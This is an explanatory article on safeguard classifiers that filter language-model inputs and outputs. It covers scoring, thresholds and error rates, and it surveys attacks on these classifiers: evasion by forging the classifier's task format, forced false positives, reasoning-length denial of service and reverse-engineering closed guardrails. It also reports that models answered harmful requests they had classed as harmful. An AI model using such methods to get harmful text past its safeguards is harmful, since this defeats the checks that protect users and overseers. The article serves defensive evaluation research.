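# Attacks on the safeguard classifiers that filter inputs to language models: targets and evaluation

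## What a safeguard classifier is and how it decides

A safeguard classifier is a model that judges whether a text breaks a safety policy, so that the system around it can block the text. Companies that run chatbots place these classifiers beside the large language model that writes the answers (the main model) to catch requests for help with weapons, computer intrusion and anything else their policies forbid. The literature also calls them guardrails or guard models. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail broadly, as an algorithm that takes a language model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. An attack on a safeguard classifier tries to get a harmful text past it, and the criterion for success depends on how the classifier turns a text into a decision.

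### Why developers add a second model

Developers train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but they add a classifier because that training does not hold up well enough against people trying to defeat it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for the classifiers that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the arrangement as defence in depth. The company trains its models to respond safely and adds further layers to catch unsafe inputs and outputs.

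An external check also has a practical advantage, according to *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these defences. It leaves the main model's weights and abilities unchanged, so a developer can revise the check independently of the model. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its model Fable 5, which it released with classifiers that blocked almost every biology query. It replaced them with narrower ones in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for the narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

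A block by the classifier and a refusal by the main model can look alike. Anthropic's API labels both "refusal", and a separate field identifies the classifier if one was responsible. A tester who ignores that field cannot tell which defence worked.

### One message, from question to answer

An input classifier scores a user's request, such as a question about a toxic chemical, before the main model answers it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers run on every request and on everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a block. When the classifier flags a request, the system either refuses it or hands it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

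If the request passes, the main model begins to write, and an output classifier checks the answer, either once it is complete or while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's deployed classifiers, describes the second arrangement. The classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the main model produces them, and a single flag stops the rest, so the user sees an answer that breaks off in the middle.

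An output classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone and then scores each new stretch of the answer together with the prompt. Their first version used about 50% more compute than separate input and output classifiers, because a larger model had to process the outputs.

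### The score and the threshold

Most classifiers reduce a text x to a single number, the score s(x). It usually lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the classifier rates the text as more likely to break the policy. The developer chooses a threshold t. The rule is then:

flag x if s(x) ≥ t, and pass it otherwise.

Kramár and colleagues write the same rule with a strict inequality, which makes no practical difference. Their classifier first computes a number z, which can be positive or negative, from the text. It then converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5.

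Many texts are easy to classify. In the examples that accompany Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small classifier for attempts to override a model's instructions, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and an open override attempt scores 1.000, so any sensible threshold t separates them. The choice of t matters for the texts in between, and some subjects produce many of these. For example, Kramár and colleagues note that harmful requests about computer attacks closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems.

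Some classifiers give a verdict without a score. Kramár and colleagues prompted an ordinary language model to act as this kind of classifier, so there was no threshold to set. To make such a classifier stricter, a developer has to reword its instructions.

### Misses and false alarms

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a harmful text, which is a missed detection or false negative, or it can flag a harmless one, which is a false positive. Researchers express both as rates:

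- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The miss rate is 1 minus recall.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags.

Each rate has its own denominator, and neither depends on how common harmful texts are.

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 can only add flags, because every text that scores at least 0.9 also scores at least 0.5. Suppose that of 100 harmful texts, 80 score at least 0.9 and another 15 score between 0.5 and 0.9, and that of 10,000 harmless texts, 5 score at least 0.9 and another 95 score between 0.5 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.9, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. Lowering it to 0.5 raises recall to 95%, which cuts the number of harmful texts that get through from 20 to 5, but it also raises the false-positive rate twentyfold, to 1%.

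A recall figure therefore means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. A common summary measure, the AUC, can obscure large differences in recall at a given false-positive rate. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful text scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. For Meta's own tests on English texts, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* gives an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for its successor. Yet with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the first version had a recall of 21.2% and the second 97.5%. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, while a working filter uses only one, usually one that produces few false alarms.

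Developers choose the threshold in different ways. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates on a set of validation texts, giving the most weight to false alarms on unrelated, harmless traffic. They then measure the errors on texts from different sources, so that the threshold isn't fitted to the texts used to test it. For several of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measure how many attacks get through. This second method makes comparisons between classifiers fairer, because each classifier places nearly the same burden on users.

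Moving a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer has to change the classifier itself. For the August update to Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology requests are prohibited, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, counting both correct and mistaken fallbacks. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and dual-use research requests (those that could serve a good or a bad purpose), but it gives no recall figure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary.

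### What a flag means when harm is rare

Harmful requests are a very small part of a general chatbot's ordinary traffic, which greatly affects how far anyone can trust a flag. In an invented but plausible case, 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It would flag 90 harmful messages and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

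| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 500 | about 590 |
| Passed | 10 | about 999,400 | about 999,410 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 15% (90 of some 590). It wrongly flags only one in 2,000 harmless messages, but most of its flags are still wrong because it receives far more harmless messages than harmful ones.

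Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful messages, precision would rise only to about 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.005%, would raise it to about 64%. At the 1% false-positive rate that Meta uses for its recall figures, the same traffic would produce about 10,000 false flags, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. This is why developers of deployed systems care about hundredths of a percent in the false-positive rate, and why some prefer to use a fallback instead of a flat refusal, so that wrongly flagged users still get an answer, though a weaker one.

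This problem is hard to see in test collections because so many of their texts are harmful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used 1,445 prompts, of which 935 called for a refusal. On that collection, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate of the example above would raise about 840 correct flags and, on average, fewer than one false flag. Its precision would look almost perfect, but that figure can't be used to estimate its precision on live traffic.

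Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. This figure is the share of all queries that the system refused, rightly or wrongly, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a system flags. The two are close when harm is as rare as in the example (0.059% of all messages flagged, against a false-positive rate of 0.05%), but they would differ more on traffic with more misuse.

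### The main kinds of classifier

**Small text encoders** turn a text into a list of numbers, from which a final layer computes a label. They don't generate text. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is one such encoder. It labels a prompt "benign" or "malicious" and takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, so a developer has to split a longer text and scan the pieces. Meta defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override the instructions given to the main model, whether or not the prompt asks for anything harmful. The classifier isn't meant to catch a dangerous question asked in plain words, so letting one through shouldn't count as a miss.

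**Language models fine-tuned on a list of harms.** A developer trains a general language model further on labelled examples until it answers with a safety verdict, often with a category. Meta's Llama Guard was an early example, and Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard followed. Some of these models have a more flexible list than others. Dong and colleagues describe the first Llama Guard as adaptable to categories that the user writes in. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, including violence, self-harm, personal data and copyright, and describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples. One version of Qwen3Guard judges a complete prompt or response. Another has an added layer that checks a response token by token as the main model writes it.

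Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". The Qwen Team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair tended to flag texts and the other to pass them, and gave this label to the texts on which they disagreed. Strict mode treats these texts as unsafe and loose mode treats them as safe, which amounts to a threshold with two settings. Which mode scores higher depends on the benchmark. On Aegis, the largest model's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, while on OpenAI's moderation benchmark it is 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two benchmarks applied different standards for what counts as unsafe, so part of a classifier's apparent error is disagreement about policy.

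**Models that read a policy.** OpenAI explains that a classifier trained on labels is not given the policy and has to infer the boundary from examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the text and a policy written by the developer, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and gives a conclusion. The developer can then change the policy by editing a document, without retraining the model. This method uses more compute per text, and OpenAI has found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

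**Probes.** While the main model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a very small classifier trained on those activations. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the products to score each token, and averages the scores over the text. Averaging works poorly on long inputs because thousands of harmless tokens outweigh a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long texts with designs that use the highest-scoring token or short window instead of the average. Google has deployed probes in Gemini based on this work. A probe needs access to the main model's internals, so a company that rents its main model generally cannot add one.

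The table gives sizes in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The sizes for gpt-oss-safeguard come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and the sizes for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma come from the comparisons by Young and the Qwen Team.

| Kind | Example | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22 million; 86 million |
| Fine-tuned on a list of harms | Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion; 8 billion |
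| | Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion |
| | ShieldGemma | 2, 9 and 27 billion |
| | Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion |
| Reads a policy | gpt-oss-safeguard | 21 billion (3.6 billion active); 117 billion (5.1 billion active) |
| Probe | Linear probe on a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations | about 190,000 |

"Active" parameters are those the model uses to process a given token, and their number indicates running cost better than the total parameter count does.

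### Why most of them are small

A classifier runs on all traffic, although the overwhelming majority of messages need no checking. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service. Classifiers can also delay responses, which Wang and colleagues measure as the average response time with the classifier minus the average without it. A check that must finish before the main model starts adds its full running time to the user's wait. On a data-centre processor, Meta's larger Prompt Guard takes 92.4 milliseconds to process a full window of 512 tokens, and the smaller one takes 19.3.

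Probes avoid most of this computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for the linear probe in the table, and roughly 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many, for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A developer can choose to use more compute on safeguards, as OpenAI does. It runs an internal model related to gpt-oss-safeguard on some of its products, and in some launches safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute. Small, fast classifiers still select which content the slower model checks, and the slower model sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait for it.

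A smaller classifier can score almost as well as a larger one on standard tests. The smallest Qwen3Guard model averages an F1 of 88.1 on English prompts, and the largest, thirteen times its size, averages 90.0. For each benchmark, the Qwen Team used the score from the better of the two modes, which inflates both averages.

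## What attacks on a safeguard classifier aim at

An attacker who alters a text to change a classifier's verdict usually wants either to get a harmful text through, which is called evasion, or to make the classifier flag harmless texts so that the system refuses legitimate users. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes evasion as an integrity violation, because the system produces the prediction the attacker wants, and denying other people the use of a service as an availability breakdown. Another class, privacy compromise, includes using a model's answers to copy it, which can help an attacker prepare an evasion.

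### The definition of evasion

Let x be a text and x′ the attacker's modified version of it. The modified text evades the classifier if four conditions hold:

1. The original text x breaks the policy that the classifier enforces.
2. The classifier flags x, so s(x) ≥ t. Otherwise there was no detection to defeat.
3. The classifier passes x′, so s(x′) < t.
4. The main model can still recover the harmful request from x′. Otherwise the pass is of no use to the attacker.

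Under NIST's general definition, which covers any kind of data, the modified sample must stay similar to the original, for example by some measure of distance, while the model's prediction changes to the one the attacker chose. For text, distance is a poor measure of whether a harmful request has been preserved, because deleting one word can make the request harmless, and a translation may keep all of the harm even though it changes every word. Condition 4 therefore requires that the request stay the same, however much the wording changes.

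*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which the harmful request has to stay in the text unedited. The main experiment used 75 harmful requests that, on their own, scored above 0.9 on Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier from Mistral AI. Under attack, the median score fell from 0.986 to 0.016, and the highest was 0.469. All 75 texts passed at a threshold of 0.5, but only 84% passed at 0.1. Whether a modified text evades a classifier can therefore depend on the threshold, so a claim of evasion has to include the threshold as well as the classifier and the policy.

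### Evasion and jailbreaking

Jailbreaking the main model has a different aim, which is to make the model carry out a request that its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. The literature often uses "jailbreak" for both aims. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, defines a jailbreak prompt as one meant to violate a model's guardrails or the order of priority among its instructions, and it counts separate classifiers among the guardrails.

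An attack on a guarded system needs both evasion and compliance, meaning that the same text has to get past the classifier and then get an answer from the main model. The main model never answers a request that the classifier flags, and it may refuse one that the classifier passes. If the system also has an output classifier, the answer has to pass that too. Kanwat measures success at the classifier alone, so those figures are an upper limit on how often the same texts would succeed end to end.

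An attacker who gets past the classifier sometimes needs no further attack to make the model comply. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked general language models to classify requests and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it had correctly classed as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Both models are old now, but the result shows that recognising harm and refusing to help are separate abilities.

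The two aims can also conflict. A classifier trained on many jailbreak stories may flag a story that would get the main model to comply, and a disguise that hides a request from the classifier may also keep the main model from interpreting it correctly. LLM Guard, an open-source filter from ProtectAI, is an extreme case, because adding a jailbreak to a harmful request makes the filter more likely to catch it. Mariaccia and colleagues found that it performed well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the plainly worded harmful requests in nine of eleven categories, and 3.3% in each of the other two.

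### Cases that look like evasion

A test can record a harmful text as having got through in several situations that don't meet the definition.

The simplest case is a rewording that removes the harm. For example, a request for a way to poison someone might become a question about which household products are poisonous. If the policy allows the new question, the classifier is right to pass it. When the rewording is automatic, nobody may notice the change. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 systems for filtering text, used a language model to paraphrase the harmful answers in its test set and found that the model occasionally shifted the exact meaning. Those answers stayed harmful or became more so, because the paraphrases dropped some of the original hedges. In other tests, paraphrasing could just as easily reduce the harm. Anyone who tests rewording attacks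 has to check what the modified text means as well as how the classifier scores it.

A harm the policy never covered fails condition 1. If a policy bans help with weapons and doesn't mention gambling, a gambling question that passes hasn't evaded the classifier, even if the tester thinks the policy should have banned it. The developer may need a wider policy, but the result isn't evidence that the classifier is easy to fool. On a benchmark with a broad list of harms, such as the eleven categories that Waibl and colleagues use, a classifier built for a narrower list will appear to miss texts its developer never meant it to flag.

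When human labellers disagree about a text, nobody can say whether condition 1 holds. Most test designers avoid such texts. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content. Mariaccia and colleagues kept a borderline category but required their reviewers to agree unanimously on every borderline or harmful label, and the reviewers discussed the cases on which they had differed. A disputed text shouldn't count as evasion unless whoever owns the policy has ruled that it is a violation, preferably before the test. But dual-use questions in biology and computer security often lie near the boundary, so a test limited to clear cases provides little evidence about attacks that work by making a request look legitimate.

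A harmful text that passes a classifier with no attack is an ordinary miss. It does as much damage as an evasion but reveals a different weakness, and mixing the two can reverse a comparison between classifiers. In Kanwat's benchmark of 600 harmful texts, the smallest ShieldGemma missed 72.0% with no attack, and the smallest Qwen3Guard missed 10.7%. An attack's bypass rate counts only the texts that the classifier flags without an attack. The strongest attack on each classifier had a bypass rate of 100% on ShieldGemma, which had flagged 168 texts, and 93.4% on Qwen3Guard, which had flagged 536. ShieldGemma's rate is higher, but it lost only 168 detections to the attack, while Qwen3Guard lost about 500.

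The last case, an encoded request that neither the classifier nor the main model can read, fails condition 4 because the attacker gains nothing. Hong and colleagues found that attacks can have a low success rate because the main model fails to carry out the transformed request, which is easy to mistake for better safety. Some requests are ruined earlier, while they are being disguised. When Waibl and colleagues had a model translate requests into less common languages, 74 of the translations still failed a quality check after five attempts.

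Waibl and colleagues nevertheless hold that a classifier should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not the jailbreak works on a particular main model. This rule is sensible because a developer may later put a more capable model behind the same classifier, and the new model may understand encoded text that the old one could not. The same text would then become an evasion, even though the classifier had not changed. Anyone counting evasions therefore has to name the main model too.

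### Why the classifier is a separate target

Attackers can exploit weaknesses that a classifier has and the main model doesn't. For example, the classifier is usually much smaller and may understand less, which would let attackers write text that the main model can interpret but the classifier cannot. An early study of classifiers as targets, *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2023), found that even a little random noise in the input could mislead the classifiers of the time.

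Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this gap in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that a filter must use less compute than the main model, because a developer could use an equally powerful filter in place of the main model, and that filter would then need its own safeguard. Their proof hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. The main model has enough compute to solve it, but a filter that runs significantly faster does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

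The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, and it shows only that some main models cannot be protected in this way. Ball and colleagues construct one such model and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they note that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks. The theorem is a fair reason to distrust any guarantee that a low-compute input filter will work for every main model, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary models are vulnerable in this way. It also concerns filters without full access to the main model's internals, so it doesn't directly cover probes.

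Measurements suggest that the gap between specialised classifiers and general language models matters mostly when someone has disguised the text. On plainly harmful content, Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference between the best specialised classifiers and the best general language models, which detected 93–96% of it. On jailbreaks, the general models had the higher median detection rate in three of four datasets. Within a family of models, however, the more capable ones did not reliably detect more, so using a larger classifier won't necessarily help.

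The gap also appears across languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested classifiers that check the actions of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) by translating the user's request while keeping the action fixed. Most of the small and openly available classifiers changed their verdicts more than random variation would explain, and the effect was larger for rarer languages. The small ones tended to miss harmful actions, with no outward sign of failure. A larger model, Qwen 3.8 27B, was an exception.

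Another weakness affects the many classifiers that are built on language models. They read their instructions and the untrusted text as one stream of tokens, so they can mistake part of the text for part of their task. The Llama Guard paper warned that the model might be susceptible to this. Kanwat tested the weakness on Shieldstral by adding text that imitated the classifier's task format and supplied a harmless passage to judge. The classifier passed all 75 requests, but it passed none when the added text was a plain order to disregard the request. In a follow-up with 39 requests, Kanwat replaced the harmless passage with an openly harmful one, and the classifier flagged every text. Shieldstral could evidently still recognise harm, but the attack had made it judge the wrong passage.

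Versions of this attack worked on all five classifiers in Kanwat's benchmark. The strongest version for each classifier, chosen after the results were in, had a bypass rate of at least 93%. A version fixed before the final tests had rates between 71.7% and 100%, which is the fairer figure because nobody picked that version for its success. The attack worked even on gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives its policy in a separate part of the prompt that user text cannot enter. Confusion about the task doesn't explain the results equally well for every classifier. ShieldGemma passed about as many texts when the added passage was harmful as when it was harmless, so its failures had a more general cause.

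Classifiers that generate no text are less likely to mistake the text they are judging for a command. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a set of small neural networks that map a text directly to a label and have no mechanism for treating it as a command. However, their F1 scores were lower than those of two general language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the same task. A text encoder or a probe has a similar advantage over a language model in resisting commands, though an attacker can still look for wordings that lower its score. A language model used as a classifier can also answer the request instead of judging it, which these other designs cannot do.

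The third weakness is that a classifier is trained on a limited sample of attacks, and attackers can try others. Kim and colleagues point out that optimising an attack text for a language model can take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as a comparable attack on an image classifier, so developers cannot produce every kind for training without a great deal of computation. They instead trained their own classifier on texts with random words and punctuation added, which takes far less. Mariaccia and colleagues found this weakness in LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which detected some elaborate jailbreaks but missed simple encodings of the same harmful content. They concluded that these classifiers were matching familiar patterns and had not learned to detect the harm itself.

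Kanwat's attempt to repair Shieldstral shows how narrowly a classifier can learn from examples of an attack. After further training on such examples, Shieldstral passed only 0.8–1.6% of attacked texts, down from 75.0%, even though the test used types of forgery and wording that Kanwat had kept out of the training. But an automated search that could see the classifier's scores still got 47 of 50 requests through. In 34 of those 47, the search found an arrangement of the added text that appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples.

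### Forcing false positives

An attacker can also try to make a classifier flag harmless requests. The victim is another user, so the attacker must be able to insert text into that user's messages or tamper with the model. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) treats this as a form of denial of service. It covers attackers who alter the prompt templates stored in a user's software, for example by exploiting a security flaw or tricking the user into adopting a bad template. It also covers attackers who corrupt the data used to fine-tune a model.

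Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on three generations of Llama Guard and three main models with their own safety training: Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They measured the share of harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems, that were refused once the attacker's text was in place. The attacker had the model's weights in white-box tests, but could only send inputs and observe the replies in black-box tests.

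| Target | Access | Harmless requests refused, across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | White-box | 39.3–97.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 64.8–97.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 81.8–98.9% |
| Vicuna | White-box | 88.5–99.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 51.3–86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 15.5–52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 12.0–15.5% |

About 30 characters of innocuous-looking text made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of requests when placed at a fixed position, and 82–84% when placed at random positions. Attacks developed on Llama Guard 3 carried over to Llama Guard 2 in 65.8% of cases, but to GPT-4o in only 0.7%. Corrupted fine-tuning data produced refusal rates of up to 77.8% on GPT-3.5 and 12.5% on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that stronger reasoning protects the newer model. All of these models have since been superseded, so the percentages are now of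 historical interest. The work's lasting contribution is to raise the question of how a classifier's false-positive rate behaves when someone is trying to increase it.

This is hard to defend against because a classifier is supposed to flag a message if any part of it is harmful. An attacker who can insert text into someone else's message could insert an openly harmful request, and the classifier would be right to flag the result. Zhang and colleagues' attack is harder to notice because the inserted text is short and doesn't look harmful, but even a perfectly accurate classifier wouldn't stop the cruder version. The developer therefore has to keep strangers' text out of users' messages, or at least record where each part came from.

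Some defences also make the classifier worse for legitimate users. The two that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced forced refusals, but on ordinary texts they pushed recall below 30% and the false-positive rate above 10%. Kanwat's retraining, which was meant to stop evasion, raised Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate from 2.4% to 22.5% on harmless texts that contained a harmless imitation of its task format.

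Later work has found easier ways to reach the victim. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), the attacker plants text in documents that a system retrieves to answer questions, without touching the user's software. When a user asks one of the targeted questions, the planted text triggers the main model's safeguards and the model refuses. Classifiers that scan retrieved documents, as Anthropic's do, are in principle vulnerable to the same attack. False positives can also rise without an attacker. In the experiments on translated requests, translating a single long instruction into Turkish raised the share of actions blocked by one classifier for agents from 12% to 92%.

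*From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a denial-of-service attack that doesn't depend on false positives. It targets classifiers that reason before giving a verdict. Planted text makes them reason for much longer, using 13 to 63 times as many tokens, and in full systems the delay grew by a factor of up to 148. Other agents that share the classifier then have to wait. If the developer has configured the system to block everything the classifier has no time to check, users lose the service. If the system lets unchecked text through instead, harmful requests can pass without fooling the classifier.

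## What the attacker is assumed to see

The difficulty of finding a text that evades a classifier depends largely on what the attacker can observe while searching. A study's threat model is its set of assumptions about the attacker's aims, knowledge and resources. Hong and colleagues treat the level of access and the number of queries as part of any reported attack success rate, because the same attack can succeed at very different rates when these change.

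### Four levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests defences under the three levels in the upper rows of the table. The bottom row covers attackers who cannot query the target before they attack it.

| Access | What one query reveals | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box) | The score, all intermediate values, and how the score would respond to small changes | Classifiers with public weights; insiders; leaked models |
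| Scores | One number, s(x) | Services that return a score for each text |
| Blocked or passed | One bit: whether s(x) ≥ t | Most deployed chatbots |
| None | Nothing before the attack itself | Attackers who prepare a text on another system |

An attacker with white-box access runs the classifier on their own computer. Besides the score, they can compute its gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in any of the numbers that represent the text inside the classifier. If the classifier represents each token by 4,096 numbers, one query with a 100-token text yields a gradient of about 410,000 values. These values are less useful for text than for images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only keep a token or replace it, and a gradient predicts the effect of a replacement poorly.

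Scores show an attacker whether they are making progress. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a change in wording lowers a text's score from 0.98 to 0.90. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped, but one who sees only the decision gets "blocked" both times and can't tell. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), attackers can also use many scores to estimate the gradient or train a substitute model, so score access can become a slow and imperfect form of white-box access.

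Attackers who see only the classifier's decisions need many more queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes that reliably fooled an image classifier. Later methods reduced that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

The usual labels don't capture all of these differences. Nasr and colleagues count access to scores as black-box, while Hong and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who sees limited signals such as log probabilities. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge of a system's design, training or logs, which need not include any scores. A claim that a classifier withstood black-box attacks is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers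 say what the attacker got back from each query.

When a system has several safeguards, it also matters whether the attacker can tell which one blocked a message. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can query each component separately, those who can query only the whole system but can see which component stopped a message, and those who see only the overall result. When the paper was written, Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a query, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. Response times can also reveal it, because a system usually replies sooner when it blocks a message at an early stage.

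McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make all refusals look similar and run every message through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. This would use more compute. It would also hide from independent testers which defence had worked, unless the developer told them privately.

An attacker may know everything about a classifier and still control only part of its input. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker has white-box access to a classifier that judges images together with text. The attacker alters harmless pictures so that they trigger false positives, then posts them online for other people to use in their requests. Because the attacker can't know what those people will write, each picture has to work with many prompts.

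### The white-box problem

With white-box access, the search for an evasion becomes an optimisation problem. Let P(x) be the set of modified versions of x that the rules of the test permit. The attacker tries to

minimise s(x′) over all x′ in P(x),

and succeeds on finding any x′ with s(x′) < t.

Every text in P(x) must preserve the harmful request, as in the definition of evasion. If a classifier gives a verdict without a score, the tester must minimise another quantity, such as the probability the classifier assigns to the verdict "unsafe".

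Let m(x) be the lowest score of any text in P(x). What the attacker can see doesn't change m(x), only how close a search is likely to get to it. If m(x) is at least t, no attacker can evade the classifier with the permitted changes. If m(x) is below t, an evasion exists even if nobody has found it.

Testers can't find m(x) by trying every text. If the rules permit 30 added tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, possible additions. The lowest score that a search reaches is only an upper limit on m(x). A successful attack therefore proves that an evasion exists, but one may also exist when every attack tried has failed.

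For the result to mean anything, the evaluator has to declare three limits:

- What the attacker may change. One test might permit only added text, while another permits any rewording that keeps the request intact. Permitting more kinds of change adds texts to P(x), so m(x) can fall but cannot rise. A classifier that withstands added text may still fail against rewording.
- How long the modified text may be. A higher limit also enlarges P(x). A limit far below what the deployed system accepts can make the classifier look stronger than it is.
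- How much compute the search may use. A larger budget leaves m(x) unchanged but gives the search a better chance of approaching it.

### The argument for white-box testing

Most people who attack a commercial chatbot don't have its classifier's weights. The argument for giving testers white-box access anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many safeguard classifiers have public weights.
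2. Closed classifiers can leak, or outsiders can approximate them.
3. More access never hurts an attacker who uses it well.
4. Surviving a strong white-box test is therefore the most informative result that a classifier can achieve.

Anyone can download the weights of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* calls white-box access realistic for classifiers of this kind. An attacker who searches on a downloaded copy faces no bans or query limits, and the company that deploys the classifier cannot detect the search. A company that uses such a classifier unchanged should assume that attackers have it too.

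Public weights don't always give an attacker everything that determines the verdict. The company deploying the classifier sets the threshold and may have trained the classifier further on its own data. A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can also keep its policy secret. To compute a probe's scores and gradients, an attacker needs the main model's weights as well as the probe's.

#### Approximating a closed classifier

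Closed weights can be leaked or exposed by an insider, and *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* lists both as situations that call for a white-box threat model. How likely the weights are to stay secret depends on the company's security, not on the classifier.

An outsider can also train a substitute model to imitate a closed system's responses. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*. They report that their copies matched the original systems' rules at a rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in API charges.

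That figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from single-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, and doesn't measure how often the copy and the original would block the same messages. In another of their measurements, Llama Guard rated responses to jailbreak prompts for toxicity. ChatGPT's responses scored 0.025 and those of its closest copy scored 0.201, about eight times as high.

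Yao and colleagues also observed each system as a whole, so a copy may reflect the main model's safety training as much as any separate classifier. They showed that an outsider can cheaply learn a good deal about a closed system's general rules, but not that an outsider can copy a particular classifier's boundary closely enough that text evading the copy also evades the original.

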